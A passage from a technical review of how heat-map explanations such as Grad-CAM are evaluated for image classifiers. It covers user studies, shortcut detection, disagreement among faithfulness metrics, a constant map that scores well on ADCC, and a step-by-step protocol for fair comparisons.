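Extremal Perturbation searches for the small area that best preserves the network's confidence. The map of the main object comes from a separate program that does not use the classifier, so it serves as a control. Grad-CAM made almost no difference on either task. On ImageNet, similar training photographs from the predicted class helped significantly more than Grad-CAM, perhaps because people could see when the photograph being classified didn't match them. But on dog breeds, both the training photographs and Extremal Perturbation made people less accurate.

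Heat maps did better on ImageNet when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest by how often each type occurs. Without human input, accepting the network's guesses above a confidence threshold gave the right decision 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the network's confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and those who also saw a heat map were right up to 88.8% of the time. But the map of the main object also helped, so at least some of the gain probably came from drawing attention to the object rather than from explaining the network.

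The error Grad-CAM can make by averaging gradients doesn't occur at the last layer of a ResNet-34, so it can't explain why Grad-CAM helped so little. Even an accurate map may not help someone decide whether a prediction is right. Nguyen and colleagues observed that heat maps often highlighted the main object whether the network was right or wrong.

In the same study, localization scores were a poor guide to whether a map would help people. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, their correlation with people's accuracy was 0.22 for IoU and 0.21 for the pointing game. For Grad-CAM on dog breeds and Extremal Perturbation on both tasks, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

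Five machine learning experts who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 76.7% for six who saw similar training photographs. This is only weak evidence that Grad-CAM doesn't help experts, because the groups were small and there was no group without an explanation.

Evidence about how explanations affect doctors is particularly scarce in mammography. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* reviewed 14 studies, and none measured effects on the people reading the images or on their workflow. Five judged the explanations only by whether they looked plausible.

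### Predicting what the classifier will do

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used a stricter test of understanding. Participants studied examples of a classifier's predictions, with or without heat maps, and then predicted its answers for new images without maps. The maps could therefore help only by teaching people something general about the classifier. A control group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching areas without using the classifier, to test whether any map would help by making people pay more attention.

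The study collected data from 1,150 people, with about 240 participants in each of its three main experiments, or 30 per group. In the first experiment, a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. After three rounds of examples, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted the classifier's answers correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen no maps and 61.4% for the control group. Grad-CAM helped more than any of the other five methods.

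The second experiment used leaves from two families that most people can't tell apart. Three methods based on gradients at the pixels gave a significant improvement, but Grad-CAM's smaller improvement was not significant. Coarse maps may be less useful when the evidence is in fine details such as leaf veins, although Grad-CAM's score was close to those of the successful methods.

The third experiment used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which a ResNet-50 had misclassified. None of the six methods helped, and people who saw Grad-CAM maps did slightly worse than those who saw none, though the difference was not significant. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed because they show only where the evidence is. A bright patch on a fox's ear doesn't show whether the ear's shape, colour or fur mattered. The methods also helped less when the highlighted regions of the two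 classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation.

The methods' deletion scores had a weak, possibly negative relationship with how much the methods helped people, so a better deletion score did not mean a more useful map.

### Finding an unknown shortcut

In the husky experiment, people saw many pictures in which the background was visible and mattered. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied a harder case, in which users don't know what shortcut to look for. They planted three shortcuts in training images: a text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. To confirm that the networks relied on these shortcuts, they added each one to other images and checked that more than 85% of predictions changed to the class linked to it.

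In one study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Only some of them were warned about possible shortcuts. Participants saw either predictions alone, as a control, or predictions with one of three kinds of explanation. The only heat map method was SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

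None of the explanations helped people detect the shortcuts without a warning. With a warning, only a method that tests concepts chosen by the user showed evidence of a benefit, and only for visible shortcuts. SmoothGrad did not help in either case.

The study included no class activation maps, but part of the problem applies to them too. If a classifier relies on a hospital tag, a map can highlight the tag only in images that contain it. Someone who checks only images without tags may see nothing unusual. Adebayo and colleagues also found false alarms, where heat maps highlighted a planted shortcut that the network did not rely on.

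*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this. Even if an explanation contains the necessary information, users still have to notice it.

### Maps as a first debugging tool

Selvaraju and colleagues give an example of how a map can help developers. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the same source but was only 82% accurate on a further test. Grad-CAM maps showed that it was using faces and hairstyles. The researchers then found that 78% of the doctors in the search results were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses without changing the number of pictures per class, and the retrained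 network reached 90% on a more balanced test.

The maps alone did not prove that the network used gender, because a face highlighted on the map could also mean that it used age or expression. The researchers had to count the training pictures and examine the network's errors to support the gender explanation. They had no comparison group without maps, and a breakdown of the errors by gender might have revealed the problem just as quickly.

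A Grad-CAM map takes a fraction of a second to compute, and a single bright patch in an unexpected place can suggest a useful experiment. The husky study is good evidence that such maps can reveal a visible shortcut in the background. They are less likely to help if the shortcut is subtle, lies on the object itself or is missing from the images the developer checks.

Adebayo and colleagues recommend checking for a suspected shortcut by computing the map on images that contain it, for the class it is linked to. Because the maps can raise false alarms, developers should then confirm the suspicion by changing the images, as the COVID-19 study did when it swapped the markers. The classifier may still rely on a shortcut even if the maps show nothing suspicious.

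## Whether the tests agree, and how to run a fair comparison

The user studies found that deletion and localization scores do little to predict which maps help people. Ablation tests also give conflicting results on the same maps. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, compared five methods on a ResNet-50 that recognises bird species. Besides deletion and insertion, they used three scores of their own. Deletion correlation measures how closely a region's value in the map matches the drop in the class score when that region is removed. Insertion correlation does the same for the rise in the score when the region is restored to a blurred photograph. Sparsity is the map's largest value divided by its mean, so it is high for maps with a small bright area.

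| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Deletion correlation | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.0286 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 5.28 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.0161 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 6.73 |
| Score-CAM | 0.0207 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 5.96 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.0215 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 8.54 |
| RISE | 0.0279 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 6.63 |

A different method scores best in each column. The first three scores might be expected to agree, because they all measure how the highlighted regions affect the output. Sparsity doesn't involve the classifier, so there is no reason for it to agree with them. Insertion correlation, which is not in the table, was between −0.12 and −0.04 for all five methods, so a region's brightness in the map was almost unrelated to the effect of restoring it to the image, possibly because the first regions restored have little effect until others complete the bird.

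### Agreement from one image to the next

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their approach from psychological testing, where several examiners who assess the same people should reach similar results. They treated each image as an examiner and ranked the heat map methods separately on each one. Using a small network trained on CIFAR-10, they tested four methods that trace the output back to the pixels, with an edge detector as a control, but did not include class activation maps.

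They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. With two methods and many images, it equals (2p − 1)², where *p* is the share of images on which the first method ranks higher. If that share is 60%, alpha is 0.04, and if it is 90%, alpha is 0.64. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable.

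The highest alpha in the study was 0.48, for pixel-flipping with the mean colour as the fill. Without the edge detector, which consistently ranked low, it fell to 0.37. With random colours as the fill, it was 0.13.

An average score can still be informative when alpha is low. A method that wins on 60% of 10,000 images almost certainly has a real advantage, but its average is little help in judging which map is better for one particular image. The best method may also truly differ between images, in which case even a perfect test would have a low alpha. A high alpha isn't enough either, because a reliable test is not necessarily valid, as *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) points out. For example, a test that always ranked methods alphabetically would have an alpha of 1 without measuring the quality of their maps.

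The order of removal changed the ranking even more than the fill did. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the most relevant pixels first, gradient times value came first with one fill, and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, came first with the other. When they removed the least relevant pixels first, gradient times value came last, SHAP came third of five, and the edge detector was among the best. An edge detector doesn't depend on the classifier, but it can do very well on this test because it gives low values to areas of uniform colour, and painting over part of such an area removes little information.

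Tomsett and colleagues also compared pixel-flipping with a test that changes one pixel at a time. Across images, the correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the method. Even two versions of pixel-flipping that differed only in the values that replaced the pixels had correlations of 0.57 to 0.77. They stress that results from one small network can show only that such tests *can* be unreliable.

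### LATEC: 17 methods and 20 tests

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison, called LATEC, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It applies 20 tests of faithfulness, stability and complexity to 17 explanation methods, including Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM. It uses ordinary images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds, with three datasets and three networks for each type. This makes 7,560 combinations, each scored on 50 examples.

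For each method, the researchers checked whether its ranks on related tests varied less than random ranks would. On images, this was true in a large majority of cases for three methods based on Shapley values, but in only about 27% of cases for Score-CAM and three others. Chance alone would give about 10%. In some of the remaining cases, the ranks may have agreed, but there were too few tests to detect it.

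Much of the disagreement comes from how the tests work. Pixel-flipping, insertion and deletion all change a few pixels at a time, and their rankings were positively correlated with each other but negatively correlated with ROAD's. Grad-CAM++ came 13th of 17 on both insertion and deletion for images, but fifth on ROAD and second on a test that removes whole segments. Klein and colleagues attribute ROAD's different rankings to its more natural fill. Another possible reason is that ROAD gives smooth maps better scores, which would help Grad-CAM++.

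They also found that occlusion, which covers patches of the image, ranked high on a test that removes patches and low on tests that remove single pixels. Score-CAM has the same kind of advantage on Average Drop.

These patterns make an average over tests hard to interpret. If a study uses three variants of pixel removal and one other test, pixel removal makes up three quarters of the average. Klein and colleagues report the spread of each method's ranks alongside the average, which at least shows that the tests disagree.

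Within each type of data, the rankings mostly stayed similar across datasets and networks, except those of class activation maps. The table gives average faithfulness ranks, where 1 is best. For comparison, it includes Expected Gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines.

| Method | Images, convolutional networks (of 14) | Images, transformer (of 17) | Scans, convolutional networks (of 14) | Scans, transformer (of 17) |
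|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 9.5 | 14 | 16.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 4 | 14 | 13 | 16.5 |
| Score-CAM | 5 | 6.5 | 8 | 11 |
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 1 |

Grad-CAM ranked third on images with convolutional networks and last on scans. Klein and colleagues found that maps of scans were blockier and less focused, and advise against using class activation maps on such data. A good result on photographs is therefore weak evidence that the same method will do well on a CT scan.

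Later studies of other kinds of images also found only partial agreement. *DocXEval* (2026), which tested explanations of models that read documents, found strong correlations among five faithfulness tests, including a version of pixel-flipping, but two others were unrelated to the rest. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) found that stability tests were the most reliable for satellite and aerial images. Faithfulness and localization tests worked less well for classes that fill much of the picture. If a forest covers the whole image, for example, removing some trees leaves many others that show the same class.

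### A half-value map that fools ADCC

Agreement between tests can't show which test is right. Domeniconi and colleagues looked for more direct evidence, first with HalfCAM, a deliberately useless map. Every pixel in it is 0.5 except one set to 0 and one set to 1.

ADCC, the score that combines coherency, complexity and Average Drop, was meant to catch such maps. It does catch Fake-CAM, which has the worst possible complexity, but HalfCAM has a complexity of only 0.5. It also never changes, so its coherency is practically 1. Multiplying a photograph by it halves the brightness but leaves every object visible. If this lowers the class probability by 10%, the score is:

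ADCC = 3 / [ 1/1 + 1/(1 − 0.5) + 1/(1 − 0.1) ] = 3 / 4.11 ≈ 0.73

Grad-CAM's ADCC on ResNet-50 was 0.75. A darker constant map, with a value of 0.3 everywhere, would score 0.82 if its Average Drop were 20%, higher than any real method that Poppi and colleagues tested on that network. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Domeniconi and colleagues confirmed that HalfCAM's Average Drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods.

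Their own score, ARCC, replaces the Average Drop part with ROAD:

ARCC = 3 / [ 1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/ROAD ]

ROAD measures the difference in effect between removing the least relevant pixels and removing the most relevant ones. Almost all of HalfCAM's pixels are tied in relevance, so the order of removal is arbitrary and the difference is close to zero. With a ROAD of 0.02, HalfCAM's ARCC would be 3 / (1 + 2 + 50) ≈ 0.06.

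ARCC still tends to improve when a map gets darker, which is the reverse of Average Drop's weakness. Suppose a map has a coherency of 0.9, a complexity of 0.4 and a ROAD of 0.6, which gives an ARCC of 0.67. Raising all its values to a high power keeps the pixels in the same order, so ROAD stays at 0.6. If complexity falls to 0.1 and coherency doesn't change, ARCC rises to 0.77, although the map contains no new information about the classifier.

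### Shapes on crowded backgrounds

Domeniconi and colleagues then created images for which they believed they knew the right answer. Each shows a circle, square or triangle, either filled or empty, with a random colour, size, angle and position. The backgrounds are crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes have the same mix of backgrounds, so the background does not help predict the class. The test images use backgrounds that were not in the training set.

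The researchers trained four networks and computed maps with ten methods, five of which produced class activation maps from a shallow layer. They measured each map's similarity to an outline of the shape, then checked how well each test's scores correlated with this similarity. ARCC had the highest correlation and Average Drop the lowest. They repeated the analysis on FunnyBirds, using that dataset's own score as the reference. Average Drop again had the lowest correlation, but ARCC and ROAD were about equal.

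The result for the shapes depends on the assumption that the networks base their decisions on the region the outline marks. Domeniconi and colleagues infer this from the accuracy of the four networks, which was about 99% for each. But a network could be that accurate while using only enough of the shape to name it, or while also using pixels outside the shape.

A network could recognise a filled square from its corners and a little of its interior. Suppose the square is 60 × 60 pixels and the network relies on only four 10 × 10 corner patches. The researchers' measure is cosine similarity, which for maps of zeros and ones is the overlap divided by the square root of the product of the two areas. A perfectly faithful map of the corner patches would score 400 / √(400 × 3,600) = 0.33, while a blurry 80 × 80 block covering the whole square would score 3,600 / √(6,400 × 3,600) = 0.75.

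The network may also need pixels outside the shape. An edge is a difference between two sides, so a filter that detects it has to cover some background. To tell an empty circle from a filled one, the network must respond to what is inside the ring, which is background. A crowded scene can also contain a ball or a hat that raises the score for "circle" in that image, even though backgrounds are uninformative on average. In these cases a faithful map should highlight some of the background, but Domeniconi and colleagues count any such highlighting as an error.

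Researchers could test the assumption by redrawing the images. If the class score barely changes when the same shape appears on other backgrounds, the network makes little use of the background. Erasing the middle or the corners of a filled square would show which parts affect the score.

The finding that Average Drop is a poor guide seems fairly reliable, because it also held on FunnyBirds and fits the results for Fake-CAM and HalfCAM. The evidence that ARCC is better than ROAD is weaker, because ARCC's lead disappeared on FunnyBirds. ARCC also rewards compact maps, so the compact shapes in this dataset may favour it.

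### How far published protocols differ

In their 2026 review of 57 papers, Eshghi and colleagues found that many of them differ in target layers, input sizes, thresholds, fills and post-processing, so they compare numbers only when the results come from a shared protocol. They also separate methods that change the classifier's training from those that explain an already trained classifier.

The review proposes that every paper include a "minimal evaluation card". The card would list the model and layer, the output the map explains, the normalization and thresholds, the number of forward and backward passes, the tests used, and whether another program, such as a segmentation model, helped produce the map. It leaves out the fill, the number of images and the uncertainty of the scores, all of which can change which method appears best.

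### A fair comparison, step by step

The first decision is what the comparison is supposed to find out, because the tests answer different questions.

| Test | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Deletion | How fast does the output fall when this fill replaces the highest-ranked pixels? |
| Insertion | How soon does the classifier recognise a blurred picture as the highest-ranked pixels return? |
| Average Drop | How much of the output remains when the map dims the photograph? |
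| ROAD | Does removing the highest-ranked pixels do more damage than removing the lowest-ranked ones? |
| ROAR | Do the marked pixels contain information that a new network can't find elsewhere? |
| Random weights | Does the map depend on what the network learned? |
| Blind zones and DiFull | Does the map highlight areas that cannot affect the score? |
| FunnyBirds | Does the map rank an object's parts by their effect on the score? |
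| Pointing game and IoU | Does the map match the region that people marked? |
| User study | Does the map help people with a particular task? |

For a comparison of faithfulness, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. Use the same trained classifier, target layer, class score and normalization for every method. Otherwise a difference in scores may come from the settings instead of the formulas. On a network with a pooled head, Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM must give identical maps at the last layer, which provides a free check of the software. To compare those three methods with each other, choose a network with a different head.

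2. Decide in advance whether the maps explain the predicted class or the correct one. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, lists this among the choices that affect ablation tests, along with the fill and the size of the removed patches. The two classes differ whenever the classifier is wrong.

3. Choose all adjustable settings on separate images. A method tuned on the test images gains an unfair advantage. The settings should also not depend on which maps look best, since that favours maps that match people's expectations. Klein and colleagues chose the methods' settings by eye, using five examples per dataset, although they later checked that the top methods' results were robust to reasonable changes.

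4. Fix the fill, the number of pixels removed at each step and the stopping point. Coarse maps also need a rule for ties. In the colonoscopy audit, *endoExplain*, the cut-off for the top 20% of pixels fell among equal values in 1,233 of 6,000 maps. It helps to report the first part of the curve separately, because Gomez and colleagues found that with 40% of a bird photograph blacked out, the network's internal features were already far from those of normal photographs.

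5. Repeat the test with a second, quite different fill, such as blur instead of black. Picard and colleagues showed that the fill can change the deletion ranking. If the order of two methods reverses, the result should be reported as depending on the fill. Averaging the two scores would hide this.

6. Include random and trivial maps. Scattered random pixels show how much damage any removal does, and a smooth random blob shows how much of a class activation map's score could come from its shape alone. HalfCAM tests whether the score rewards a map without content. Eigen-CAM shows how well a method can do without using the class. If a real method can't beat these controls, its score is not evidence of faithfulness.

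7. Add a map that is simply brightest in the centre, because photographers tend to put objects there. On two further colonoscopy datasets, such a map had an average IoU of 0.146 and 0.182. The five class activation maps ranged from 0.088 to 0.162 on the first and from 0.101 to 0.195 on the second.

8. Compare the methods image by image and give a confidence interval for the average difference. Suppose two methods' scores each have a standard deviation of 0.26 across 500 images, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. Treating the scores as independent gives an interval of about ±0.03, but using the paired differences gives ±0.01, enough to confirm a lead of 0.02. In the colonoscopy audit, Grad-CAM++ peaked outside the polyp 11.6 percentage points more often than Grad-CAM, with an interval from 5.2 to 18.6. The gap between HiResCAM and Eigen-CAM was 1.7 points, with an interval from −1.7 to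 5.2, so it could be due to chance. If several images come from the same patient, the analysis should treat them as a group, because they are not independent.

9. Repeat the comparison on several networks, including one of a different design, and train at least one design more than once. The LATEC results show how far a class activation map's rank can move between designs, and the colonoscopy audit found large differences even between training runs.

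10. Report every test separately, including those that disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends this because no single measure is authoritative. A combined score such as ADCC or ARCC should come with its parts, so that readers can see whether a lead comes from the ablation test or from compactness.

11. Give the number of forward and backward passes and the time per image on the same hardware. Readers can then judge whether a small improvement is worth the extra computation.
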